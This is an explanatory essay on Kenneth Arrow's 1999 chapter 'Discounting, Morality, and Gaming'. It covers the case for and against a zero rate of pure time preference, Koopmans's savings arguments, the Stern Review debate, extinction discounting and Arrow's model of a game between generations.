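# Kenneth Arrow's "Discounting, Morality, and Gaming": the case against a zero rate of time preference

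## The question Arrow asked and the case for a zero rate

*Discounting, Morality, and Gaming* (1999) is a nine-page chapter by the American economist and Nobel laureate Kenneth Arrow about how much weight a society should give to the welfare of people who will live long after today's decision-makers have died. Arrow found it reasonable to hold the impartial view, on which everyone's welfare counts equally, whenever they are born. He declined to adopt it because he thought that a society that acted on it would have to save an intolerable share of its income. He concluded that welfare may count for somewhat less the later it comes, and he defended this conclusion with the idea that people owe a good deal to others, but not everything.

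### Origin of the chapter

Economists had argued for decades about how to compare present costs with distant benefits before they reached a temporary agreement. In 1977 Resources for the Future (RFF), a research institute in Washington, held a conference on the rate that governments should use for energy investments. The economist Robert Lind wrote a primer for the resulting book, published in 1982. Portney and Weyant (1999) recall in *Discounting and Intergenerational Equity* that for about fifteen years, the standard answer to anyone who asked which rate to use was "See Lind."

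Climate change reopened the dispute over discounting. Arrow was a lead author of the chapter on discounting in the 1995 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. He and his co-authors described two opposed schools of thought without trying to reconcile them. In December 1995 he set out his own view in a lecture to the World Congress of the International Economic Association, *Intergenerational Equity and the Rate of Discount in Long-Term Social Investment*. He said in it that his discussions with the other lead authors had been clarifying, "if only by way of disagreement".

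RFF and Stanford University's Energy Modeling Forum then organised a workshop, held in late 1996 according to Tóth (2000), *Intergenerational equity and discounting*. The organisers asked every author whether a project with effects over hundreds of years is just a longer version of a thirty-year project, how to value it if not, and whether cost-benefit analysis suits such decisions at all. Arrow issued his paper as a Stanford working paper dated 26 December 1996, and it also became the second chapter of the book that Paul Portney of RFF and John Weyant of the Forum edited.

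The lecture was also published in 1999, in a different volume, and the two texts overlap heavily. Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern (2018), in *Should We Discount the Welfare of Future Generations?*, find the same two arguments for discounting in both. Arrow set irreversible investments aside in the lecture, but in the chapter, according to Tóth's summary, he analysed them with a model of a game between successive generations and found no case for discounting them at a lower rate. In the chapter he also invoked what the philosopher Samuel Scheffler calls an "agent-centered prerogative", a permission to give one's own interests extra weight, as Rendall (2019) notes in *Discounting, Climate Change, and the Ecological Fallacy*. The lecture cites Scheffler for the same idea but doesn't use the phrase.

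### Discounting and the formula for the rate

Discounting converts a future gain or loss into an equivalent amount today. It is compound interest in reverse. At a yearly rate r, one unit due in t years is worth e^(−rt) units now, so when t is large, small changes in r have large effects. In the lecture, Arrow gave the example of one unit due in fifty years, which is worth 0.61 today at 1%, 0.14 at 4%, and less than 0.01 at 10%. Economists had proposed rates at both ends of that range, and 10% was official policy in the United States for twenty years. Raising the rate from 4% to just 5% cuts the value from 0.14 to 0.08, and Arrow doubted that anyone could distinguish between those two rates by reasoning.

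Arrow expected a delay of about fifty years between a cut in carbon emissions and its main benefits. Carbon dioxide accumulates, so one year's cut barely changes the amount in the atmosphere, and only a sustained effort makes a difference. Discounting has a much larger effect over longer spans. Portney and Weyant suppose that the world's yearly output in 2200 will be $8 quadrillion. Discounted at 7%, the rate that the US Office of Management and Budget recommended, it has a present value of about $10 billion. By that calculation, it would not be worth spending more than about $2 per living person to prevent the loss of that year's entire output.

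The rate in these examples is the social discount rate, which applies to consumption, meaning goods and services. Arrow used a standard formula for it:

r = ρ + θg

Here g is the yearly growth rate of consumption per person. The elasticity of marginal utility, θ (theta), measures how fast an extra unit of consumption loses value as people grow richer. With θ = 1.5, a 1% rise in consumption lowers the value of the next unit by about 1.5%, and a doubling lowers it by nearly two thirds. θg is therefore the rate at which extra consumption loses value because its recipients will be better off. The remaining term, ρ (rho), is pure time preference, the yearly rate at which welfare counts for less merely because it comes later.

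The formula follows from a short calculation. Suppose a society judges policies by the sum of utility at every date, weighting utility at date t by e^(−ρt). An extra unit of consumption at that date adds e^(−ρt) times its marginal utility, the satisfaction that unit brings. If marginal utility is proportional to c^(−θ), where c is consumption per person, and c grows at the rate g, then marginal utility falls at the rate θg. The unit's present value therefore falls at the rate ρ + θg. Arrow left out population growth.

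In the lecture, Arrow called the term θg "fairly uncontroversial". An extra unit of consumption does less good to a rich person than to a poor one, regardless of when each lives, so someone who cares equally about all generations can accept this part of discounting. If climate change made later generations poorer than the present one, g and therefore the whole term would be negative, and an extra unit for them could be worth more than a unit today, as Chichilnisky and colleagues point out.

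Pure time preference does not depend on anyone's circumstances. Chichilnisky and colleagues illustrate it with two lives that are identical except for their starting dates. At a ρ of 2%, a life that starts 35 years from now counts for half as much as one that starts today, even though the later person is no richer or happier.

The choice of θ can affect the discount rate r more than the choice of ρ does. *A philosopher's guide to discounting* (Mintz-Woo 2021) gives the usual ranges as 0 to 1.5% for ρ, 0.5 to 4 for θ and 1 to 3% for g. At 2% growth, moving θ across its range changes r by seven percentage points, while moving ρ across its range changes r by 1.5 points. Philosophers have still focused mostly on ρ, probably because it raises the clearer moral question.

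### Ethical and descriptive rates

The two schools in the IPCC chapter, called prescriptive and descriptive, disagreed about where a discount rate should come from. In the lecture, Arrow preferred "ethical" to "prescriptive". In the ethical approach, an economist sets ρ and θ according to how a society ought to weigh the interests of different generations. In the descriptive approach, the economist bases the rate on the returns that investors actually earn, because public projects have an opportunity cost. If private investments yield 7%, a government that diverts money from them into a climate project yielding 3% leaves future generations with less than they could have had.

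Arrow agreed that the private return is the right comparison to the extent that public spending displaces private investment. But governments pay for public projects largely with taxes, which fall more heavily on consumption than on investment, so much of the money would never have earned the private return.

He also doubted that there was a single market return to observe. The official American rates of 10% in 1972 and 7% in 1992 came from studies of corporate investment, where returns include a reward for risks that firms cannot insure. An investor who held only short-term Treasury bills, which carry almost no risk, would have earned an average of 1% a year after inflation between 1889 and 1978. An economist using the descriptive approach could therefore arrive at a low rate.

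More important for the moral question, future people take no part in today's markets. Only people alive now decide how much to spend on reducing emissions, and later generations bear the consequences. Arrow thought this decision was a matter of moral obligation and could not, even in principle, be treated as a contract between generations. Market data could not settle it, because "ethical judgments are not represented on the market". Portney and Weyant raise a practical difficulty that supports the same conclusion. An investment at 7% might in theory compensate the people of 2200 for the damage that an abandoned climate project would have prevented, but the people of 2100 could spend the fund first.

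Arrow used introspection in place of market data and checked the results. An economist proposes an ethical rate, works out how much an ideal economy would save if it followed that rate, and rejects the rate as too low if the amount is implausibly high.

### The impartial view

The case for setting ρ at zero is older than the theory of growth. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick wrote that, at least from a universal point of view, the period in which someone lives "cannot affect the value of his happiness", in a passage quoted by Chichilnisky and colleagues. This follows almost immediately from Sidgwick's utilitarianism, which judges actions by the total happiness they produce. A year of happiness adds the same amount to that total whichever century it falls in.

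Arrow quoted Sidgwick's successors in the lecture. Frank Ramsey, the Cambridge mathematician who founded the theory of optimal saving in 1928, called the discounting of later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and attributed it to "the weakness of the imagination". A.C. Pigou said it showed that "our telescopic faculty is defective". Both treated pure time preference as a kind of mistake, but Roy Harrod treated it as a vice, calling it "a polite expression for rapacity and the conquest of reason by passion".

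Ramsey was less consistent than the famous line suggests. Later in the same paper he discounted future utility at a constant rate, and Arrow drew attention to a talk Ramsey gave to friends at Cambridge. Ramsey told them that the world would one day cool and everything would die, but that "its present value at compound interest is almost nothing". The remark shows how Ramsey felt about the distant future, but it doesn't answer his own charge that this feeling is a poor guide to what is right.

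One can also reject utilitarianism and still hold the impartial view. John Rawls, utilitarianism's leading critic, held in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that pure time preference is unjust in a society, because the living would be exploiting their position in time to favour their own interests. His objection is about fairness between people and does not depend on adding up happiness. The philosopher Derek Parfit (1981) conceded that remoteness in time roughly corresponds with other facts that matter morally, but argued that the correspondence is too rough to give any reason to discount for time itself. If later effects are less certain, for example, an analyst can allow for that uncertainty directly.

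These verdicts rest on a principle that Arrow himself found compelling. Philosophers call it universalizability, which holds that a moral judgment may treat people differently only because of morally relevant properties, never simply because they are different people. It can be pictured as the view of a disinterested spectator, who may take into account that future people will be richer but not that they are further away in time. Arrow observed that cost-benefit analysts already count everyone equally when they assess a policy whose effects are immediate, and asked why they should not count future people equally too. Even after rejecting a zero rate, he described the requirement of equal treatment as "itself reasonable".

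One objection to a zero rate is that people discount their own futures all the time, and in saving for their heirs they discount their heirs' welfare too. Arrow began the lecture with this tension between everyday conduct and moral principle. Chichilnisky and colleagues answer that individual impatience, however common, is not a moral reason for ranking people by date of birth. Someone who prefers pleasure now to pleasure at seventy is making a trade within one life and may bear the consequences personally, whereas a generation that discounts its successors' welfare leaves the consequences to other people.

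They add an argument that the economists William Vickrey and John Harsanyi devised independently of each other. In it, a person must choose a policy while facing an equal chance of being any member of society. If the population is fixed and finite, this person has every reason to give each life the same weight, including lives that start later.

People who hold the impartial view can still discount future welfare for the risk that humanity dies out, because a generation that never exists has no welfare to protect. Chichilnisky and two colleagues defend this extinction discounting, which looks like pure time preference but weights each future generation's welfare only by the probability that it will exist. The people who do exist still count equally. One of those colleagues, Peter Hammond, had planned a paper on the subject with Arrow, who would have contributed any objections he had, but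 it never reached a first draft.

### The rates Arrow proposed

Arrow still held that ρ must be positive, because of the saving that a zero rate would demand. In the lecture he put it, "very tentatively", at about 1%. With θ at 1.5 and consumption per person growing at about 1.2% a year, the formula gives 1% + 1.8%, or slightly under 3%. He tended to expect faster growth, perhaps because the gains from computing and telecommunications had yet to appear. With 2% growth, which he thought nearer the historical rate, r is about 4%. Someone who held the impartial view but accepted his other numbers would set ρ at zero and get 1.8% or 3%.

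Arrow did not derive the 1% figure. An argument that zero is too low does not explain why the rate should be 1% instead of 0.5% or 2%, and he acknowledged that a more definite answer would take more analysis than he had given. The numbers are best attributed to the lecture alone, since Tóth's summary of the chapter gives no figure for the rate.

A ρ of 1% makes little difference over a decade or two. But it halves the weight of a life in about seventy years, and leaves roughly 14% of it after two centuries and less than 1% after five.

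## The argument that a zero rate demands too much saving

Arrow's ρ of about 1% depends on his claim that zero is too low. He took two arguments for that claim from the economist Tjalling Koopmans. The first is a logical argument that no satisfactory ranking of infinitely long futures can treat every generation alike, which Chichilnisky and colleagues call the strong Koopmans argument. The second, which Arrow called the "weak Koopmans argument", is that equal treatment would oblige people to save far more than anyone could reasonably ask of them.

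### The strong argument

Koopmans considered a world that lasts forever. Each policy then leads to an infinite stream of consumption, and choosing between policies means ranking the streams. He required the ranking to be continuous, so that a tiny change in a stream never makes it jump in the order. It also had to be sensitive, so that a stream ranks above another if it is better on at least one date and never worse. In papers published in 1960 and 1964, he showed that any ranking meeting these conditions must display impatience in at least some comparisons. Arrow called this a "crushing answer" to the case for equal treatment.

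Part of the difficulty with a zero rate is that adding up welfare over an infinite future can fail to identify the better of two streams. Suppose people enjoy one unit of welfare a year forever in one stream and two units a year in another. The second stream is better, but both undiscounted totals are infinite. Discounted at 1% a year, the totals are 100 and 200, so the second stream ranks higher. Koopmans's theorem is more general because it also covers rankings that do not add up welfare.

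Arrow admitted that the argument "seems recondite", so he gave an example in the lecture. Everyone receives the same amount of goods in every period, and the goods perish at once, so nobody can invest. Then the first generation alone gets a single opportunity to invest. For each unit they give up, people in every later period receive α extra units, forever. Without time preference, the first generation's loss is finite, while the gains to infinitely many later generations add up without limit, so any sacrifice is worthwhile. The first generation might never have to give up everything, because their last units of consumption could be infinitely valuable to them. But however much they invest, short of their entire income, it would be better to invest still more.

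Pure time preference makes the total gain finite, but the sacrifice can still be large. Arrow put no numbers on his example, but if α is 5%, θ is 1.5, ρ is 1% and the opportunity lasts for one year, the best choice is to give up about 65% of that year's income.

Kaplow (2006), in *Discounting Dollars, Discounting Lives*, notes a related puzzle about exhaustible resources. If such a resource is the only source of consumption, a zero rate over an infinite horizon can imply that no one should ever use it, because an equal share for each of infinitely many generations would be zero.

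Arrow's example could be called artificial, since an investment that is possible today should also be possible tomorrow. He replied that a sound ranking should work for any physically possible set of options, even unrealistic ones. Economists already assume that a consumer can compare any two alternatives, although in practice people choose only among those they can afford. He then set this defence aside and changed the example so that the investment was available to everyone.

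### Savings in a linear economy

The weak argument uses the linear production model, in which output is a fixed multiple α of capital, K. Whatever people do not consume adds to capital:

dK/dt = αK − c

Arrow took the utility of consumption to be c^(1−θ)/(1−θ), with θ above 1. Utility then has an upper bound, so a best plan can exist even when ρ is zero. Ramsey had solved this case in 1928, and the solution follows from the formula for the discount rate.

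On the best plan, the return on investment equals the social discount rate. If the return were higher, society would gain by saving more, and if it were lower, by saving less. Therefore α = ρ + θg, and when ρ is zero, consumption grows at the rate α/θ. Capital has to grow at the same rate, because otherwise people would either run out of it or accumulate more than they ever used. Net investment is then gK and income is αK, so the savings ratio is g/α, which equals 1/θ.

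If θ is 1.5, people should save two thirds of their income. The estimates Arrow cited put θ at 1.5 or less, so he treated two thirds as a minimum. The return α does not affect this share. A higher return makes saving more productive, but it also makes later generations richer, so an extra unit does them less good. With this utility function, the two effects cancel.

Arrow considered the saving required by a zero rate an "incredible and unacceptable strain" on the present generation. Ramsey had remarked that his own rule required saving "greatly in excess of that which anyone would normally suggest". Arrow concluded that equal treatment conflicts with a strong intuition that morality cannot demand excessive saving of any one generation, "or even of every generation", so spreading the burden evenly would not remove his objection. If α is 5%, consumption doubles about every 21 years, and the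 people who benefit are better off than those who save. This makes the burden hard to justify as help for the needy.

When ρ is positive, consumption grows at the rate (α − ρ)/θ, and the savings ratio becomes

(1 − ρ/α)/θ

At an α of 5%, Arrow's ρ of 1% lowers the savings ratio from 67% to about 53%. Lowering it to 25% would require a ρ slightly above 3%. At that rate, welfare a century from now counts for about 5% as much as welfare today.

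This is a serious problem for Arrow, who tested discount rates by the saving they imply. Someone who finds a 67% saving rate intolerable is unlikely to accept 53%. In the linear model, his test supports a much higher ρ than the one he proposed.

### Diminishing returns

The constant return on capital is the most doubtful part of the model. In standard growth models, long-run growth comes from technical progress instead of saving, and each additional machine adds less to output than the one before. The return on capital therefore falls as people save more, so the best plan involves much less saving.

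Let Y be output, a capital's share of income, and d the yearly rate at which capital wears out. The net return on capital is aY/K − d. Setting this equal to ρ + θg gives a ratio of capital to output of a/(ρ + θg + d). In a steady state, capital and output both grow at the rate g, so people have to invest (g + d)K each year to cover growth and wear. The gross savings ratio is therefore

a(g + d)/(ρ + θg + d)

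With a = 0.3, g = 2%, d = 5% and θ = 1.5, the gross saving rate is about 26% when ρ is zero and 23% when ρ is 1%. Much of this investment only replaces worn-out capital. Net saving, which Arrow's model measures, is about 9% of net income when ρ is zero and 8% when ρ is 1%, and few people would call either figure intolerable.

These are steady-state figures, and a society that starts with little capital would save more at first. James Mirrlees and Nicholas Stern calculated the whole path in 1972 for an economy with a capital share of 0.375 and technical progress of 3% a year. With ρ at zero and θ at 2, the best savings ratio was between 19% and 29%. The linear model gives 50% for the same ρ and θ.

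A larger capital share brings Arrow's problem back:

| Capital's share of income (a) | Gross savings ratio, ρ = 0 | Gross savings ratio, ρ = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 26% | 23% |
| 0.6 | 53% | 47% |
| 0.9 | 79% | 70% |

A capital share of 0.3 is reasonable for machines, buildings and similar property. But education and research also reduce present consumption and raise later output, so an economist who counts skills and knowledge as capital will use a larger share. Nakano and Nishimura (2026), in *Optimal longevity of a dynasty*, conclude that without discounting, growing economies "demand the ultimate sacrifice from the current generation". In their example of such an economy, where the capital share is 0.992 and capital wears out completely in each period, people consume less than 1% of output.

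But a broader definition of capital also broadens the definition of saving. Spending on schools and laboratories then counts as saving, and people already spend a lot on both. A saving ratio of 53% on this measure is therefore less alarming than saving 53% of ordinary income.

With a capital share of 0.3, a zero rate and Arrow's ρ of 1% both give moderate savings ratios, and with a share of 0.9 both give extreme ones. The savings test therefore does not single out 1% in any of these cases. The savings ratio depends far more on how quickly returns to capital diminish than on whether ρ is zero or 1%.

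### The dispute over the Stern Review

The same argument came up again in 2006, when Stern led a review of the economics of climate change for the British government. The Stern Review called for strong, immediate cuts in emissions. It set ρ at 0.1%, solely to allow for the risk of human extinction, and θ at 1.

Partha Dasgupta, an economist at Cambridge, complained in *Accounting for well-being* (2006) that the Review had treated one important aspect of the analysis "cavalierly". In a passage quoted by Econlib, he applied the Review's values to an economy with a 4% return on investment and found that the current generation would have to save 97.5% of its GDP. The figure follows from the linear formula, since (1 − 0.1/4)/1 = 0.975.

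Brad DeLong, an economist at Berkeley, answered that Dasgupta had misread his own model. Output in the model is Haig–Simons income (consumption plus any increase in wealth), which is very different from reported GDP. According to Econlib, DeLong considered a 77.5% ratio of consumption to output "far from absurd". Stern objected that the 97% figure came from a very artificial model. The Review had given the 1/θ result and warned that it depended heavily on the assumptions.

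Dasgupta defended the model in *Discounting climate change* (2008). His measure of capital includes skills, knowledge, health and ecosystems, so it already covers the sources of growth that a separate term for technical progress would represent. If he added one, consumption could grow faster than any constant exponential rate, which no economy has done for long. He agreed that the model was artificial but thought that only a simple model would let people see which ethical assumption produced a result. In the large computer models used for climate policy, nobody can trace the effect of a single parameter.

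His defence supports using a linear model to test ethical assumptions, but it does not show that the Review's values would require saving 97% in practice. The required saving rate still depends on how fast returns diminish and on what counts as saving.

### Choosing θ instead of ρ

Dasgupta used Arrow's argument but drew a different conclusion. He found the case against discounting future welfare hard to rebut and kept ρ close to zero, blaming the excessive saving on the low value of θ. With the Review's ρ and a 4% return, the savings ratio falls to about 49% at a θ of 2, 32% at 3 and 24% at 4. DeLong agreed that θ was the important parameter and thought the Review should have tried values from 1 to 5.

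Raising either θ or ρ reduces saving in a growing economy, but for different reasons. A higher θ means a stronger objection to inequality, so it favours the present generation for being poorer, while a higher ρ favours that generation for coming first. If consumption is falling, a higher θ favours the poorer people who come later, but a higher ρ still favours the richer present generation.

Geir Asheim and Wolfgang Buchholz proved in 2003 that for any consumption path that wastes nothing and never declines, some utility function makes that path the single best one when every generation's welfare counts equally. In the linear model, for example, a θ of about 1.9 and a ρ of zero produce the same 53% savings ratio as Arrow's θ of 1.5 and ρ of 1%. The proof assumes that later consumption always costs less, in present terms, than earlier consumption. That assumption may not hold in a climate emergency,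 but where it does, a dislike of heavy saving is not in itself a reason for pure time preference. Kaplow notes that some opponents of discounting would limit the required sacrifice directly, as Parfit also proposed.

Raising θ creates a problem too, because θ also applies to transfers between people alive today. Dasgupta compares someone who consumes $360 a year with someone who consumes $36,000. A 1% loss to the poor person is as bad as a 50% loss to the rich one if θ is 2, and as bad as a 93% loss if θ is 3. He concedes that values this high are hard to reconcile with how little rich countries give in foreign aid. But Arrow's position has a similar difficulty, since a positive ρ is hard to reconcile with the equal treatment Arrow called reasonable.

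### Extinction and the strong argument

None of this answers the strong argument, which does not depend on how much people would save. Chichilnisky and colleagues first question whether Koopmans meant his theorem to apply to society. In 1960 he wrote that he aimed to define impatience for an individual consumer, and used an infinite horizon only to avoid the complications of ageing and a finite life. Peter Diamond, who worked with him on the 1964 paper, told Stern that the results should not decide whether to discount the welfare of future generations. Arrow quoted Koopmans as having "an ethical preference for neutrality" between generations. This clarifies what Koopmans believed but does not refute the theorem, and Chichilnisky and colleagues accept that the same mathematics applies to a society that lasts forever.

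Their main reply is that humanity will not last forever. The theorem concerns a ranking of every conceivable infinite stream, and a ranking of a narrower set can avoid the contradiction. Arrow insisted that a ranking should cover every physically possible stream, but an investment that pays people α forever is not physically possible, given the risk of asteroid impacts and the gradual brightening of the sun.

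They return to the choice made behind a veil of ignorance, in which a person has an equal chance of being anyone. With infinitely many people, no such lottery exists, because infinitely many equal probabilities cannot add up to one. They therefore make the chances equal on the condition that a person's generation comes into existence. The approach requires two assumptions:

- Each person's utility has an upper and a lower limit.
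- The expected number of people who will ever live is finite. If generation t has n_t members and exists with probability σ_t, the sum of σ_t × n_t over all generations must be finite.

Under these assumptions, they prove that society can coherently maximise the sum of each generation's total welfare multiplied by σ_t, which is extinction discounting. The resulting ranking is complete, continuous and sensitive, and gives equal weight to everyone who exists. The second assumption holds if the population eventually stabilises and the yearly risk of extinction does not approach zero, but it fails if the population grows forever faster than the chance of survival declines.

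The first assumption should have been acceptable to Arrow, who had argued in his work on risk that utility must be bounded. But the utility function in his savings model is unbounded, since it falls without limit as consumption approaches zero.

The theorem shows that impartiality between generations is coherent, but the required sacrifice remains large. With the Stern Review's extinction risk of 0.1% a year, α at 5% and θ at 1.5, the linear model still gives a savings ratio of about 65%. In Arrow's example of a one-year opportunity, the optimal sacrifice is about 92% of income. Anyone who relies on extinction discounting still needs another answer to the weak argument, such as diminishing returns or a higher θ.

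### Arrow's later statements

Arrow returned to the subject in *Global Climate Change* (2007), a short article on the Stern Review. He credited Koopmans with pointing out that a zero rate implies much higher savings than "those we observe", and wrote that he was "convinced by this argument". In the lecture, he had instead called such saving morally unacceptable. Smith's *Stern, Climate Policy and Saving Rates* separates these two objections, attributing the moral one to Dasgupta and the descriptive one to the economist Martin Weitzman. The descriptive objection is a weaker ethical argument, because people may save less than they should.

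He also now thought that a θ of 2 or 3 was reasonable. In the linear model with a zero ρ, these values lower the savings ratio from two thirds to a half or a third, so his revision weakened the case for a positive ρ.

He held that the choice of ρ did not matter for climate policy. He used the Review's figures to estimate that unchecked climate change would be equivalent to a certain loss of 20% of output by 2200. He treated this as a fall in yearly growth from 1.3% to 1.2%, and assumed that preventing it would cost 1% of output every year forever. With θ at 2, prevention was worthwhile at any ρ below 8.5%, and he knew of no estimate that high.

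The size of that margin depends on the simplifying assumption that the loss of growth is steady and begins at once, so that preventing it brings benefits within a few years. In the lecture, Arrow expected the main benefits to take about fifty years to arrive. If people gain nothing for fifty years and the benefit then builds steadily to 20% in 2200, the threshold falls to about 2%. Prevention still passes at Arrow's own rate of 1%, but the result now depends on ρ.

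Arrow continued to discuss the question with Hammond over lunches at Stanford, where he again gave Koopmans's two arguments as reasons to discount. Chichilnisky and colleagues wonder whether he was eager to revisit the subject because he had begun to doubt what he wrote in 1999, though they acknowledge that nobody can now find out.

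## Arrow's alternative: limited obligation and a game between generations

Arrow thought the case for equal treatment still had force despite the savings argument. In the last part of the lecture, he looked for a view that respected that case without requiring such heavy saving. He proposed that each generation owes something to all later generations but may favour itself.

### A permission to favour oneself

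Arrow began with a saying of the first-century rabbi Hillel: "If I am not for myself, then who is for me?" Hillel then asked who he would be if he were not for others. Arrow took this to mean that people have obligations both to themselves and to everyone else, and that neither cancels the other.

Samuel Scheffler had defended a similar view in *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982). Consequentialists hold that people must always do whatever has the best results overall, and in the usual version everyone's interests count equally. Scheffler objected that people do not normally see their lives from such an impersonal standpoint. He proposed an agent-centred prerogative, which lets people give their own interests "a certain proportionately greater weight" (quoted by Rendall). If that weight is two, people may either accept or refuse a loss unless others would gain more than twice as much.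 Scheffler put no number on the weight, but he meant it to be limited.

Arrow had already used the idea in a 1981 model of income redistribution, in which people care equally about everyone else but more about themselves. Parfit, an opponent of discounting, referred him to Scheffler's work.

To apply the idea to saving, Arrow treated each generation as a separate agent with its own interests. A generation then tries to maximise

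u(c₀) + β[u(c₁) + u(c₂) + u(c₃) + …]

where u(c₀) is its own utility, the other terms are the utilities of later generations, and β is a number below one. If β is 0.5, the next generation counts for half as much as the present one, and so does a generation born in a thousand years. Under pure time preference, by contrast, the weight keeps shrinking towards zero.

### Evidence from a survey

Arrow supported these weights with a survey reported in *Preferences for Life Saving Programs* (Cropper, Aydede and Portney, 1994). The survey asked about 3,000 American households in 1990 and 1991 to choose between hypothetical government programmes. In a typical question, two pollution programmes cost the same and the government could afford only one. Programme A would save 100 lives now, and programme B would save 200 lives in 25 years. A second question changed the number of future lives, or the delay,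 to make the rejected programme look better.

The median respondent considered saving one life today equivalent to saving 2.3 lives in five years, six in 25 years or about 44 in a hundred years. These ratios imply yearly discount rates of roughly 17%, 7% and 4%, so the rate falls as the delay grows.

Arrow reported that respondents gave returns in a hundred years very little more weight than returns in two hundred. But the longest delay in the surveys was a hundred years, so this must be an extrapolation. The answers also fit poorly with his proposal, which gives all later generations the same weight, β. Under that proposal, a life saved in a hundred years should count about as much as one saved in 25, yet the median respondent required seven times as many lives at a hundred years as at 25. The surveys are better evidence for a falling discount rate than for equal concern for all later generations.

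Some of the answers did not express pure time preference. Cropper and colleagues found that among Washington-area respondents who always chose to save lives now, 31% expected technical progress to help future people and 15% said the future was uncertain. About a tenth of all respondents preferred the later programme even when it saved fewer lives.

### The game and its solution

The weights describe what a generation wants, but no generation controls what happens after it. It can decide only how much to consume and how much capital to pass on. The next generation makes the same decision and also favours itself. How much the present generation should save therefore depends on what it expects its successors to do.

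Phelps and Pollak (1968) had analysed this problem in *On second-best national saving and game-equilibrium growth* as a game with one player per generation. Arrow adopted their approach in the lecture but left out the details of the solution. The linear production model and the utility function from his savings argument are enough to derive the solution.

Let R be the return on capital over one generation, so that each unit passed on becomes R units for the next. Suppose every later generation passes on a share s of its wealth. The present generation has wealth W and chooses its own share, x. It consumes (1 − x)W. The next generation receives RxW and consumes (1 − s)RxW, and after that consumption grows by a factor of sR per generation. Utility changes by a factor of (sR)^(1−θ) each time, so the utilities of all later generations add up to

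u((1 − s)RxW) / [1 − (sR)^(1−θ)]

This total is finite if θ is above 1 and consumption is growing. The present generation multiplies it by β, adds its own utility, and chooses the x that makes the sum as large as possible. At that point, the utility it loses by saving slightly more equals β times the utility that later generations gain:

(1 − x)^(−θ) = β[(1 − s)R]^(1−θ) x^(−θ) / [1 − (sR)^(1−θ)]

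W has cancelled out, so a rich generation and a poor one make the same choice. In equilibrium, every generation's share is the best response to the same share chosen by its successors, so x = s. Substituting s for x and rearranging gives

s^θ = R^(1−θ)[β + (1 − β)s]

Now compare a planner who controls all generations and multiplies the weight on welfare by a constant factor D from each generation to the next. On the planner's best path, one unit of consumption today is worth as much as R units for the next generation, discounted by D. Marginal utility falls by a factor of (sR)^(−θ) per generation, so 1 = DR(sR)^(−θ), or s^θ = DR^(1−θ). The planner and the competing generations therefore save the same amount if

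D = β + (1 − β)s

D is a weighted average of β and 1, with weights 1 − s and s. The next generation consumes a share 1 − s of any extra wealth, and the present generation values that consumption at β. The remaining share, s, goes to later generations. The next generation saves until passing on one more unit is worth as much to it as consuming it. The present generation gives those who benefit from the saving the same weight β as the next generation does, so it counts the saved share in full, at a weight of 1.

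Laibson (1996), in *Hyperbolic Discount Functions, Undersaving, and Savings Policy*, solved the same game for a person whose successive selves disagree about saving. His formula includes an additional discount factor for every period. Setting that factor to one produces the equation above and makes his equivalent discount factor β + (1 − β)s.

If the return is 4% a year over a 30-year generation, R is about 3.24. With θ = 2 and β = 0.5, s is then about 0.48 and D is about 0.74, which corresponds to a ρ of about 1% a year. This happens to be the figure Arrow proposed. With his θ of 1.5, ρ is about 0.8%.

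The share s is not Ramsey's savings ratio. It is a share of wealth, which includes inherited capital, and a generation has to pass on 31% of its wealth just to keep the capital stock constant. To find the corresponding share of income, one can put the equivalent ρ into the yearly formula from Arrow's savings argument:

| Weight on later generations (β) | Share of wealth passed on (s) | Equivalent ρ per year | Savings ratio (share of income) |
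|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 0 | 50% |
| 0.75 | 52% | 0.4% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 48% | 1.0% | 37% |
| 0.25 | 42% | 1.9% | 26% |
| 0.1 | 36% | 2.8% | 14% |

A generation in this model would have to value itself four times as much as any later one to bring its savings down to about a quarter of income.

### What the equilibrium justifies

Arrow concluded that his analysis "provides a foundation for the positivity of pure time preference", but the game supports a weaker conclusion. It predicts that generations with these preferences would save as if they discounted welfare at a constant rate. It does not show that anyone should judge policies by that rate. In the example with a β of 0.5, the equivalent planner gives people born in 300 years about 5% of the weight of people alive today, while the present generation gives them 50%, the same as it gives its own children's generation.

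Each generation would also like its successors to save more. It weights all its successors equally, so it would like them to follow the plan for a zero ρ and pass on 56% of their wealth, but they pass on only 48%. If every generation from the present one on passed on 52%, each would be better off by its own standards, even though it favours itself. The generations cannot agree to this because most of them do not exist yet. Since they would all prefer a different outcome, the equilibrium is a poor guide to what they ought to do.

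Foresight has little effect on the share of wealth a generation passes on. A generation that wrongly expected its successors to follow its wishes would pass on 47%. In *Who Saves More, the Naive or the Sophisticated Agent?*, Groneck, Ludwig and Zimper (2024) proved that in models with a finite horizon, people who foresee such conflicts save more than people who don't if θ is above 1. Those who foresee the conflicts expect too little saving later and partly make up for it by saving more themselves.

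The equivalence with a constant discount rate also depends on the model. Arrow said that it holds at least for power utility functions, but the derivation above also needs a constant return on capital. According to Borissov, Pakhnin and Wendner (2021), in *The Neoclassical Growth Model with Time-Inconsistent Decision Making and Perfect Foresight*, economists know much less about whether it holds when returns vary. One case where it is known to hold combines diminishing returns with logarithmic utility. Laibson shows that a game with a fixed last period has exactly one equilibrium, which approaches the one above as the horizon lengthens, but an infinite game also has others.

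Later generations can offset even an irreversible investment by passing on less of everything else. This may be why Arrow, according to Tóth, found no case in the chapter for discounting such investments at a lower rate.

### Limiting the sacrifice directly

Parfit had considered the argument from excessive sacrifice in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He thought that people who believe morality cannot demand too much of one generation should say so directly, because a limit on required sacrifice is no reason to count later welfare for less.

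The difference matters most when helping costs little. Suppose a government can prevent one of two equally bad disasters at a trivial cost, one a century away and the other three centuries away. Neither choice requires an excessive sacrifice, yet a ρ of 1% makes the later disaster count for only about 14% as much as the earlier one.

Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1998) develop a similar proposal in *The Value of Limited Altruism*. They recommend that a group maximise everyone's total welfare, with equal weights, while keeping its own welfare above a chosen minimum. If the group accepts a lower minimum, total welfare never falls. Under unequal weights, a group that becomes more generous can reduce total welfare. Suppose it gives itself a weight of 1, a second group 1/2 and a third group 1/3. If it raises the second group's weight, some of that group's extra resources come from the third,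 which already has the greatest need.

Arrow's weights largely avoid this problem because β is the same for everyone born later. They also avoid part of Parfit's objection, since a generation using them would treat the two distant disasters as equally important. The objection applies fully to the constant ρ that Arrow ultimately recommended.

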